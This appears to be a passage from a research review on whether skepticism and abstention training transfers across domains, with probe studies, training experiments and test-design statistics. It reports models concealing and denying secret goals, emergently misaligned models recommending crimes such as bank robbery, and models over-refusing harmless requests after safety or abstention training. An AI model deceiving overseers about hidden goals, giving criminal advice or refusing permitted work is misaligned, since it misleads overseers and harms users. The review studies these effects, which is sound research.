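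The probes also failed when the user told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that setting, the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these examples had an AUC of 0.28 on the five ordinary types, meaning it tended to rate lies as more honest than honest statements. This would make sense if the probe partly tracked literal truth.

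A single probe trained on all the domains together worked on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on one domain fail to find it. However, the combined probe had seen examples of sycophancy, so its success there isn't transfer. The researchers also raise the possibility that it added several separate signals together, which a probe with 8,192 numbers to work with has plenty of room to do.

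They also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers. The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This treats all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100. Ying and colleagues instead used

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

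where w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. Suppose there are two dimensions with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, so they look like near opposites. The new measure gives 99.75/100.25, or 0.995, because the dimension on which they disagree hardly varies.

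This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), versus 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is partly to be expected, because the new measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly, another probe with very similar scores must do well too. The measure also can't predict transfer to a domain with no labeled examples, since it requires a probe trained there. But it shows that two signals can look unrelated by cosine similarity and still be nearly the same in practice.

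The fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to change what the domains share. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on four of the ordinary types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. The researchers suggest that this separation of sycophancy from the other types may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they didn't test whether it causes the behavior. In two Qwen models, the separation appeared only when the researchers trained the probes with a different setting.

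Ying and colleagues looked for domain-specific directions by removing the general directions from the activations and then training new probes. Many of these probes performed well on their own domain and close to chance on the others. The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B along both kinds of direction as it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects were small, and steering didn't reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. A test of factual knowledge also favors directions derived from factual statements. Still, the experiment suggests that the signal that best detects falsehood across domains may not be the best one to strengthen.

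Asking a model to judge a statement can also change the signal. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original one in many layers. Probes trained on arithmetic also became better at recognizing true facts. Similar internal changes may partly explain why asking for a credibility rating changed what models did next in the experiments on false notices described earlier, though nobody has tested this.

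### Doubts with different causes

A model can be unsure because a question is ambiguous, because information is missing or because the evidence conflicts. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used words that express doubt or certainty to build a direction for each of these kinds of doubt and one for general doubt. Steering models along these directions could make them hesitate even on simple questions.

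We can't tell from this how much the four kinds of doubt have in common, because the method forces their directions to be at right angles. In a preliminary test without this constraint, the researchers compared activations on pairs of prompts with and without each kind of doubt. The direction for general doubt was associated with words such as "dubious", "suspicious" and "questionable", which people also use about sources. But the researchers didn't test whether a model uses the same signal to doubt a source as to doubt its own answer, which would be the most useful thing to know in judging whether abstention training could produce source skepticism.

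### Saying "I don't know" and refusing on safety grounds

The evidence about abstention and safety refusal is better. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In two prompts from one set, the user asks how to find the phone number of a character in a novel, which a model can't know, or of a named neighbor, which it shouldn't reveal. In the other two, the user asks for the number of the Library of Congress or of their building manager, which a model can help with.

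The researchers tested three small chat models and a copy of each that they had fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal. They kept only prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the examples are unusually clear. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between the prompts that models refused and the matching ones that they answered. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

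The shared part may have more to do with declining than with doubt. Son and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model began its reply. The direction shared by abstention and safety refusal made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the last layers, where abstention was associated with uncertainty and safety refusal with law and privacy. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

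Probes trained on safety refusals transferred to abstentions much better than the reverse. They distinguished abstentions from ordinary answers with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, where chance is 0.50, while probes trained on abstentions reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals. The pattern also held in two newer models.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusal depends more on the shared signal, but the prompts may be a simpler explanation. Many of the abstention prompts mention something invented, so a probe could do well by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help it recognize a request for a neighbor's phone number. A badly placed cutoff could also explain part of the low accuracy.

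### When one kind of refusal increases another

A shared signal for declining makes transfer possible, but the transfer may be unwelcome. While choosing which fine-tuned copies to study, Son and colleagues measured how each kind of training affected the other kind of refusal. The safety training was meant to teach models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. In the next table, the trivia columns give the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. The last column gives the percentages of harmless requests resembling dangerous ones that Llama, Qwen and Gemma refused, in that order.

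| Training | Trivia: Llama-3-8B | Trivia: Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia: Gemma-2-9B | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 / 20 / 17 | 45 / 30 / 25 | 68 / 20 / 12 | 26 / 35 / 83 |
| Abstention only | 52 / 9 / 40 | 44 / 11 / 45 | 53 / 9 / 37 | 60 / 55 / 69 |
| Safety only | 49 / 19 / 32 | 39 / 21 / 40 | 45 / 13 / 42 | 12 / 20 / 80 |
| Abstention, then safety | 57 / 12 / 30 | 45 / 12 / 44 | 67 / 9 / 24 | 15 / 18 / 32 |
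| Safety, then abstention | 42 / 8 / 50 | 41 / 15 / 44 | 44 / 11 / 45 | 75 / 66 / 84 |

Safety training alone made all three models decline many more harmless trivia questions. We can check whether they had become better at recognizing what they didn't know by comparing the drop in right answers with the drop in wrong ones. If a model withheld answers at random, right answers would make up the same share of the withheld answers as they did of all its answers before training.

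| Share of the drop that came from right answers | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the model withheld answers at random | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| After safety training | 96% | 37% | 76% |
| After abstention training | 51% | 7% | 59% |

By this rough measure, safety training made only Qwen more selective. Gemma did about as well as it would have by withholding answers at random, and Llama did worse. Abstention training made all three more selective, though Llama and Gemma still lost many right answers. The measure is rough because training can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

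Abstention training also changed how often the models refused harmless requests. Llama's refusal rate rose from 26% to 60% and Qwen's from 35% to 55%, while Gemma's fell. These changes occurred even though the probes had transferred poorly from abstention to safety refusal, so how well a probe transfers is an unreliable guide to how far the effects of training will spread.

The order of training mattered. Abstention training followed by safety training kept the number of right answers fairly close to its original level, reduced wrong answers in all three models and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. In the reverse order, the models gave far fewer right answers and refused between 66% and 84% of harmless requests. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers in general when it comes first. Later abstention training may also have partly undone the practice in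 accepting harmless requests that was part of the safety training.

The probe results were almost the same for both training orders. In Llama, probes trained on safety refusals detected abstentions with an accuracy of 0.85 whichever training came first, but one version of the model refused 15% of harmless requests and the other refused 75%. A developer who relied on these probes would have missed this difference.

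## When narrow training changes a model's behavior in general

Llama-3-8B refused more than twice as many harmless requests after training that taught it only to say "I don't know". Fine-tuning can also change behavior that is much less related to the training. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

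Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The models still answered most questions normally. When the team trained models on much the same code, but with requests saying it was for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Training on secure code didn't cause it, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

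Training a model on bad advice can have the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while right answers to the same questions did not. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Rewarding another model for wrong answers had a similar effect. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

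Nadaf's own experiment reproduced only part of the original result. Qwen2.5-14B gave no misaligned answers before training. After training on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was at least as high after training on the "security course" version (between 4.5% and 8.0%). A more sensitive measure, based on how the first training step changed the probability of misaligned answers, showed a small difference in the expected direction. The stated purpose of the code may matter less in some models than the original experiment suggests, or the rates here may be too low to show its effect.

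### What sort of speaker would say this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of people and fictional characters in its training text. Developers then fine-tune it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. If the assistant gives a certain answer in a training example, the model becomes more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

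Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably careless or malicious and might well recommend crimes too, whereas someone who writes the same code because a teacher asked for it is just following instructions. The explanation also covers a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior this explains. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that their account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

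If they are right, it matters what sort of character would object to eleven customer testimonials. A careful scientist would, but so would a contrarian who objects to everything. A training set of only weak claims fits both. Adding sound claims that the model must accept would make the set fit only the scientist, because the contrarian would reject those claims too.

### Misbehavior that fades with distance

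Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's activations on the training prompts and on several hundred test prompts from real chatbot users. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt, then trained the model and scored how harmful its answers were.

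Answers tended to be less harmful when the prompt was further from the training data. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. This overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the layer that gave the strongest correlation.

They also changed the format of the training data while trying to keep its content. For example, they turned a conversation about blood donation into a programming exercise. Such changes cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Misalignment also fell when they turned insecure code into advice, even though this should have made the training data more like the test questions. The rewriting may have changed more than the format.

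Training on insecure code and telling a model to act evil had different effects on average. With an evil prompt, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 after the training. The models varied widely, though, and for one of them the prompt and the training produced nearly the same pattern. If training switched a model to an evil character, the two patterns should be similar, so these results count against a uniform change of character. But a character could also come through more strongly in some settings than in others.

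Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. This effect of format is consistent with both explanations, because questions and answers look more like the test and also show the assistant itself saying the harmful things.

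### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model to use a friendly tone can reduce its accuracy, though the two have no obvious connection. They first reported this in July 2025, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in the style of a close, supportive friend, with instructions to keep every fact. They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

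The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. After the warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
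| Question only | about 7 |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations wasn't harmful in itself.

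The warm models hadn't lost much knowledge. All but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of academic knowledge and arithmetic, and the warm models refused dangerous requests about as often as before. They seem to have used their knowledge less well in open conversation. Sycophancy was part of the problem, but it can't explain the extra errors on trivia questions where the user stated no belief.

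The experiment can't show that a cold or skeptical tone makes models better at judging claims, because the users' stated beliefs were always wrong. A model that contradicted everyone would have done well, and so would one that could tell which users were mistaken. The main analysis also left out answers in which a model said it didn't know, so we can't tell whether warmth affected how often models said this.

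### Training a model to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The training covered both replies, so the model practiced making mistakes as well as admitting them.

The researchers then gave the model much longer assignments, such as booking travel, with instructions to pursue a second goal and keep it secret. When they asked about this goal afterward, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and the F1 score for detecting hidden goals rose from 0 to 0.98. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the assignment, compared with none for the original model.

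The researchers also tested the trained model on the same assignments with no hidden goal. It falsely confessed in at most 1% of these cases, so it hadn't just learned to confess indiscriminately. But the cases were easy to tell apart because the hidden goal was written in the model's instructions. The model only had to report honestly what it could already read, while skepticism often requires working out whether something is true.

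Another limitation is that the training made the model less likely to follow a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's. It followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its openness may therefore have come from ignoring the order to keep a secret, though the researchers doubt that this was the main cause. The wording of the question also mattered. Multiple-choice questions about a hidden goal worked better than open-ended ones, and questions about whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well.

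Variations on the method gave the most useful results for skepticism training. When the model learned only to admit mistakes already in the conversation, and not to make them itself, it revealed no details on any of the four assignments. In another version, the researchers used difficult questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the transfer disappeared when the model learned to call that answer false, which was correct, but much of it returned when the model learned to call the answer true, as it apparently believed.

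Honesty seems to have generalized only when the training examples were honest given what the model believed. This could be a problem for R-tuning on questions the model answered confidently but incorrectly. The model may learn to say it is unsure of answers it believes, which would be poor training for reporting its own uncertainty. This is speculation, since the experiment didn't test abstention.

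### Training a model to be random

Language models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked repeatedly for a random city, a model tends to name the same few. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw numbers from mathematical distributions such as the bell curve. Each prompt named a distribution, gave its parameters and asked for one number. On 12 types of distribution that weren't in the training data, the training typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of its original level.

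The researchers then asked for random names, animals, foods and landmarks in ordinary language. Among 100 answers to the same request, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to as much as 49% for Qwen3-14B, and from 6% to as much as 40% for Gemma-3-27B. Variety increased clearly in eight of the 12 models and fell in three small ones. Many models also became worse at arithmetic word problems, perhaps because the training used short answers without reasoning.

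This is transfer from numbers to words, but the ability is different from recognizing when an answer is correct, a distinction Baldelli and colleagues also make. A model imitating a fair die should output "four" about one time in six, and no roll is the correct answer. A model asked for the capital of Australia should answer "Canberra" every time if it has learned the fact, and report low confidence if it hasn't. A model could learn to imitate a die very accurately and still assign 90% confidence to answers that are usually wrong.

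### A skill or a character?

There are two broad accounts of what fine-tuning teaches a model. On the skill account, the model learns to respond in a certain way to certain cues, such as a small sample or a familiar prompt format. On the character account, it learns what kind of speaker it is. The two accounts lead to different expectations for the model described at the start of this report, which a company trained to judge medical claims.

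| Situation | Skill account | Character account |
|---|---|---|
| A legal claim with a familiar flaw, in the training format | Much more doubt, and better discrimination | More doubt |
| The same claim in a long email | Little change | More doubt |
| Small talk, or questions about the model's own answers | Little change | More hedging and lower confidence |
| Claims that the model doesn't know enough to judge | Little change, unless the cues are present | More doubt, but no better discrimination |
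| Training examples that say the user asked for criticism | Much the same effect | A narrower effect |

The prediction about missing knowledge follows because changing a model's character doesn't give it new facts. If a model can't tell which court rulings are still in force, a more cautious character would only make it reject more statements about them, true and false alike. The model could still get better at telling true statements from false ones where it already has the relevant knowledge and hadn't been using it, as happened with the hidden goals.

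Training a model to play a character may not change what it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model was convincing in these roles, but when challenged it defended the period's false beliefs only 14% of the time, and readings from probes for truth barely changed. An emergently misaligned version of the model defended false claims 56% of the time, and the probe readings changed considerably more. Training can therefore change only how a model speaks or also what it treats as true, and a skeptical tone doesn't show which has happened.

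None of these researchers set out to compare the two accounts for skepticism, so matching their results to the accounts requires inference. The warmth study fits the character account well, because examples that taught only a tone also affected accuracy. So does the mistake-admission study, where the test had little in common with the training except that someone asked for honesty. The "security course" control fits it too, at least in the original experiment. Nadaf's strongest evidence also points this way. When a set of internal directions linked to recklessness was removed throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But this also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so it doesn't separate the broad effect from the narrow one.

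Several results from earlier sections, including the extra refusals after abstention training, also look like changes in a model's character. Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B became less overconfident on new subjects but was barely better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This fits a general increase in caution, but the result would look the same if the model had only learned to give lower confidence numbers.

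Other results fit the skill account better. A model that had learned to abstain stopped abstaining when the prompt no longer mentioned "I don't know". Learning to rate one answer didn't help models compare two, though a model that had become more aware of its own limits should have improved at both. The random-number training probably fits the skill account too. Its effect carried over to new subjects, but the training and test prompts both asked for something random and told the model to output only the answer.

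Training with RLCR on HotpotQA gave strong results, improving discrimination on new datasets, but these results fit both accounts. The model may have become a more self-critical speaker that used knowledge it already had, or it may have learned a skill that it uses when asked for a confidence figure.

Both accounts may be partly right, because a model can learn a character that appears only in response to certain cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found evidence of this when it tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on good behavior afterward, and wording the training prompts to ask for the bad behavior. Each seemed to work on ordinary tests, but the models were still broadly misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues. Similarly, a model trained to be skeptical might act like a careful reviewer on any subject when a prompt resembles its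 training, but still believe the landlord's website when it doesn't.

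## How to test whether skepticism has transferred

To find out how far a model's skepticism transfers, a tester has to change the material one step at a time and compare the model with a suitable control at each step.

The first step is to settle whether the training targets stated confidence, abstention or source skepticism. It also helps to choose the main measures in advance, because a large test produces many numbers and some will look good by luck. At least one main measure should capture discrimination (d′ or AUC), and another should capture the overall level of doubt (the threshold or average confidence).

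The table lists test conditions for a model trained to rate short medical claims with an instruction to check the evidence. The conditions are ordered roughly from most to least similar to the training task.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| New questions | A medical claim that was not in the training set |
| New subject | A legal claim in the same wording |
| New format | A medical claim in the middle of a long email |
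| New task | Two medical sources disagree, and the model must give one estimate |
| No reminder | The instructions omit "check the evidence" |
| Action instead of judgment | The user asks the model to order a supplement that a website recommends |

The order is only a guide. One model stopped abstaining when its instructions no longer mentioned "I don't know", and a change of subject might have affected it less than this small change of wording did.

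Each condition should change one thing. For example, testing short medical claims, short legal claims, medical emails and legal emails separates the effect of the subject from the effect of the format.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a similar test for people who have used AI to check claims. They judge new claims without the AI after a delay, because something fresh in memory can be mistaken for lasting learning. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the tests after fine-tuning it on something unrelated.

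### The transfer table

The results fit in a table with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Each cell is a gain:

gain = score after skepticism training − score after neutral training

The second score comes from a control, a copy of the same model fine-tuned for as long on data unrelated to doubt. The invented example below shows gains in d′ for telling weak claims from sound ones.

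| Trained on | Tested on medicine | Tested on law | Tested on personal finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Law | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Half medicine, half law | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

In this table, training on medicine helps with law much more than training on law helps with medicine. A tester who ran only one row would miss this difference. If all three rows used the same number of examples, the mixture's better result on finance must come from variety rather than extra practice. A second table with the same rows and columns should show how the threshold moved.

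The choice of control can change the result a lot. In *Beyond Belief*, training the control models only on genuine requests made them more willing to act on false notices. When Llama-3.1-8B first rated each notice, training on false notices reduced its harmful actions by 70 percentage points compared with the control, but by only 50 points compared with the original model. The 20-point difference comes from the control training, which increased harmful actions. A more neutral control would be trained on a task such as summarizing the same notices. Reporting the original model's score as well lets readers see whether the control training changed the model's behavior.

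Another useful comparison is the control model with a one-sentence reminder to check the evidence. However, even an irrelevant message can change a model's ratings. When the researchers put an unrelated message of similar length before the texts, Gemma-2-27B's credibility ratings fell by 0.19 points for generated texts and 0.30 points for genuine ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. A tester should therefore compare the reminder with irrelevant text of the same length.

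### The transfer ratio

A single number can summarize how much of an improvement carries over:

transfer ratio = gain on untrained material / gain on trained material

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, training on confidence figures raised AUC by 0.17 on the trained subjects and by 0.05 on new ones, so the ratio is 0.05/0.17, or about 0.3. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.45 based on the published margins of error. The experiment also compared the trained model with the original model and had no neutral control, so any fine-tuning that taught the answer format might have produced part of both gains.

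The ratio depends heavily on the choice of trained material in the denominator. The model trained on all three subjects gained 0.24 on arithmetic and 0.11 on trivia. Its ratio would have been 0.2 if the researchers had used only arithmetic and nearly 0.5 if they had used only trivia, even though its performance on new subjects would have been the same.

Unequal starting points also distort the ratio. Before training, the model's AUC averaged 0.60 on the trained subjects and 0.65 on the new ones, so it had slightly less room to improve on the new ones. Training closed 42% of the distance to a perfect score on the trained subjects and 14% on the new ones, which gives a corrected ratio of about 0.35. The correction is small here, but it can be large when a model starts near a perfect score. If the model had started with an AUC of 0.95 on a new subject, it could have gained at most 0.05, so even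 perfect performance there would have given an uncorrected ratio of only 0.3.

The ratio is meaningless when its denominator, the gain on trained material, is very small. If AUC rises by 0.01 on trained material and 0.02 on new material, the ratio is 2, but both changes may be noise. If training instead lowers AUC by 0.06 on trained material and 0.03 on new material, the ratio is 0.5, the same as if AUC had risen by those amounts. It is best to report both gains beside the ratio, and to omit the ratio when the gain on trained material could plausibly be zero.

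### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

| Control | False conclusion without it |
|---|---|
| Genuine counterparts | The model recognizes weak evidence, when it really rejects everything |
| Answerable questions | The model knows when to abstain, when it really abstains on anything that looks hard |
| A condition that asks for no confidence or credibility rating | The model is careful in ordinary use, when the question itself prompted the care |
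| Test items absent from the training data | The model can judge unfamiliar claims, when it really remembers these ones |
| Several training runs | The method works, when one run was lucky |

The genuine counterparts must match the false items in urgency, technical detail and style. The answerable questions should include hard ones that the model can answer. The test should use the same items with and without asking for a rating, so that the difference between the two conditions measures the effect of asking.

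Keeping test items out of the training data is hard because a developer can check the fine-tuning data but usually can't check the enormous body of text that the model learned from first. In *Beyond Belief*, two models rated recent credible news about 2.1 points above false claims from fact-checking sites on the seven-point scale, but rated genuine information only 0.4 to 0.6 points above texts that other models had newly written to mislead. The researchers suspect that the models had partly recognized the fact-checked claims.

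The gap was also small because a model could believe most of the newly written texts without making a mistake. Two people audited 150 of them and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading, with none verifiably false. The researchers reported this and wrote a separate set of false notices for the tests of harmful actions. Anyone who generates test items with a language model should audit the labels in the same way.

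Invented facts avoid the memory problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) taught a small model facts about fictional events, about half of which it could then recall. They asked it each question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. At first, its "yes" and "no" answers were only weakly related to which questions it got right (d′ of 0.20). After they trained it on ordinary trivia to judge what it knew, its d′ on the fictional facts rose to 0.65. The model couldn't have done this by recognizing famous names, because the fictional facts contained none.

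Several training runs matter because two runs of the same method can produce quite different models. *Beyond Belief* found that, without a rating question, the defended Llama acted on real attacks 27 percentage points less often than the control, averaged over three runs. But a 95% interval based on the differences between runs ranges from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. Testing more attacks wouldn't have narrowed this interval much, since the uncertainty came from the training. Five runs of each model would be a reasonable minimum for a serious claim.

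### How many test items?

Suppose the control rejects 50% of weak legal claims, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 55%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the two models face different claims, the number of claims each one needs is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen standard: (1.96 + 0.84)². With 0.50 and 0.55 this gives 7.85 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560. Slightly different approximations give up to about 1,570. Many published tests are much smaller than this.

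Giving both models the same claims makes the comparison more efficient. Some claims are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out when the tester compares the models claim by claim. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case:

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₂ − p₁)²

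Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. The test needs about 780 shared claims if ρ is 0.5, and about 310 if it is 0.8, which is possible for two copies of one model. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, pairing typically cut the required number by a factor of 2.15.

Kotawala warns against taking a figure for one group from a standard formula and multiplying it by 1 − ρ. In one example, this gives 515 items when the right answer is 1,028.

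These numbers apply to each kind of item in each column of the transfer table. Detecting a five-point change in how often the model wrongly rejects sound claims needs a separate calculation. Showing that the gain on law is five points smaller than the gain on medicine takes about twice as many items per subject, because both gains are uncertain.

Related test items provide less evidence than independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true margin of error was three times the simple estimate. Ten claims from one legal website may share a weakness, so a tester should treat them as a group.

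Asking a model the same question several times also reduces noise, up to a point. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model on 2,000 medical claims, half weak and half sound, and trains a control model to summarize the same claims. It makes five copies of each model and tests all ten on 800 weak and 800 sound medical claims, 800 weak and 800 sound legal claims, and 1,600 legal questions with known answers.

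Each copy sees every legal question twice. The first time it must answer and state its confidence, and the second time it may say "I don't know". The first answer shows whether an answer the copy later withheld would have been right. Kumaran and colleagues used this order in their study of abstention.

The control and the trained model both get 60% of the legal questions right. The next table compares the control with three possible results for the trained model. In all three, training worked in medicine. The trained model rejects 85% of weak medical claims, compared with 55% for the control, and both reject 10% of sound ones. The trained model's d′ in medicine is therefore 2.32, compared with 1.41 for the control.

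| Measure | Control | Real transfer | Moved threshold | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak legal claims rejected | 50% | 75% | 75% | 51% |
| Sound legal claims rejected | 12% | 12% | 31% | 12% |
| d′ for legal claims | 1.17 | 1.85 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Average confidence on legal questions | 85% | 72% | 66% | 85% |
| AUC of that confidence | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Abstains when it would have been wrong | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
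| Abstains when it would have been right | 4% | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| d′ for abstention | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Real transfer and a moved threshold give the same first row but different values of d′. With real transfer, d′ rises by 0.68 in law and 0.91 in medicine, a ratio of about 0.74, whereas a moved threshold gives a ratio of zero.

A company that looked only at calibration would choose the wrong model. The control's average confidence is 25 points above its accuracy, and this gap falls to 12 points with real transfer and to 6 with a moved threshold. But the model with the moved threshold has learned nothing about which answers to trust. Both models would withhold 192 wrong answers, but the one with the moved threshold would also withhold about 154 right ones, compared with 77 for the one with real transfer.

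The "no transfer" column needs care, because a difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test was too small. Trattner makes the same point about tests of people. The company should decide beforehand on the smallest gain worth having, such as 0.2 in d′, and conclude that there was no useful transfer only if the whole margin of error lies below it. With 800 claims of each kind and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the margin is about 0.14 on either side, before allowing for differences between runs. A measured gain of 0.03 would then narrowly rule out a gain of 0.2.

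Real results are usually less clear. Discrimination can improve while the threshold for accepting a claim also rises, and the company then has to decide whether the better judgment is worth rejecting more sound claims. The skill may also carry over to a new subject but not to a new behavior, as when the model judges legal sources better but its confidence in its own answers is no more informative than before.

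### Training one behavior and testing the others

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains one of the three behaviors and tests both of the others. Steyvers and colleagues list abstention among the tasks for future studies. Wu and colleagues report abstention rates for a model trained to state its confidence, but they counted every answer below a chosen confidence level as an abstention. Those rates show how useful the stated confidence is for filtering answers, but not whether the model would decline to answer on its own.

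Park and colleagues come closest. They trained small Qwen2.5 models in three ways and measured how well each model's "yes" or "no" to "Do you know the answer?" matched whether it answered trivia questions correctly. The abstention training was R-tuning, the confidence training taught models to give accurate confidence figures, and the third method rewarded models directly for answering the yes-or-no question correctly. The table shows d′ before and after each kind of training.

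| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0.44 → −0.24 | not tested | not tested |
| Confidence | 0.20 → 0.43 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.64 → 0.77 |
| Knowing what it knows | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.94 |

Confidence training carried over a little. Abstention training appears to have made the model worse than chance, but that result probably rests on very few answers. After training, the model got 21% of the trivia questions right, and its "yes" or "no" was correct 78.5% of the time, almost exactly the 79% it would have scored by always saying no. The published figures imply that it said yes to fewer than one question in a hundred. So R-tuning did affect a question the model had never trained on, but it did so by making the model doubt nearly everything.

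The researchers also tested the third method on ordinary questions with permission to say "I don't know", which its training had never included. The 3-billion-parameter model's decision to answer or abstain matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. A stricter score required the model's answer, its "yes" or "no" and its decision to abstain all to agree. This rose from 29% to 60%, above the 51% that the model would have scored by always claiming to know and always answering. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55% on the stricter measure, below the 61% it would have scored with the same strategy.

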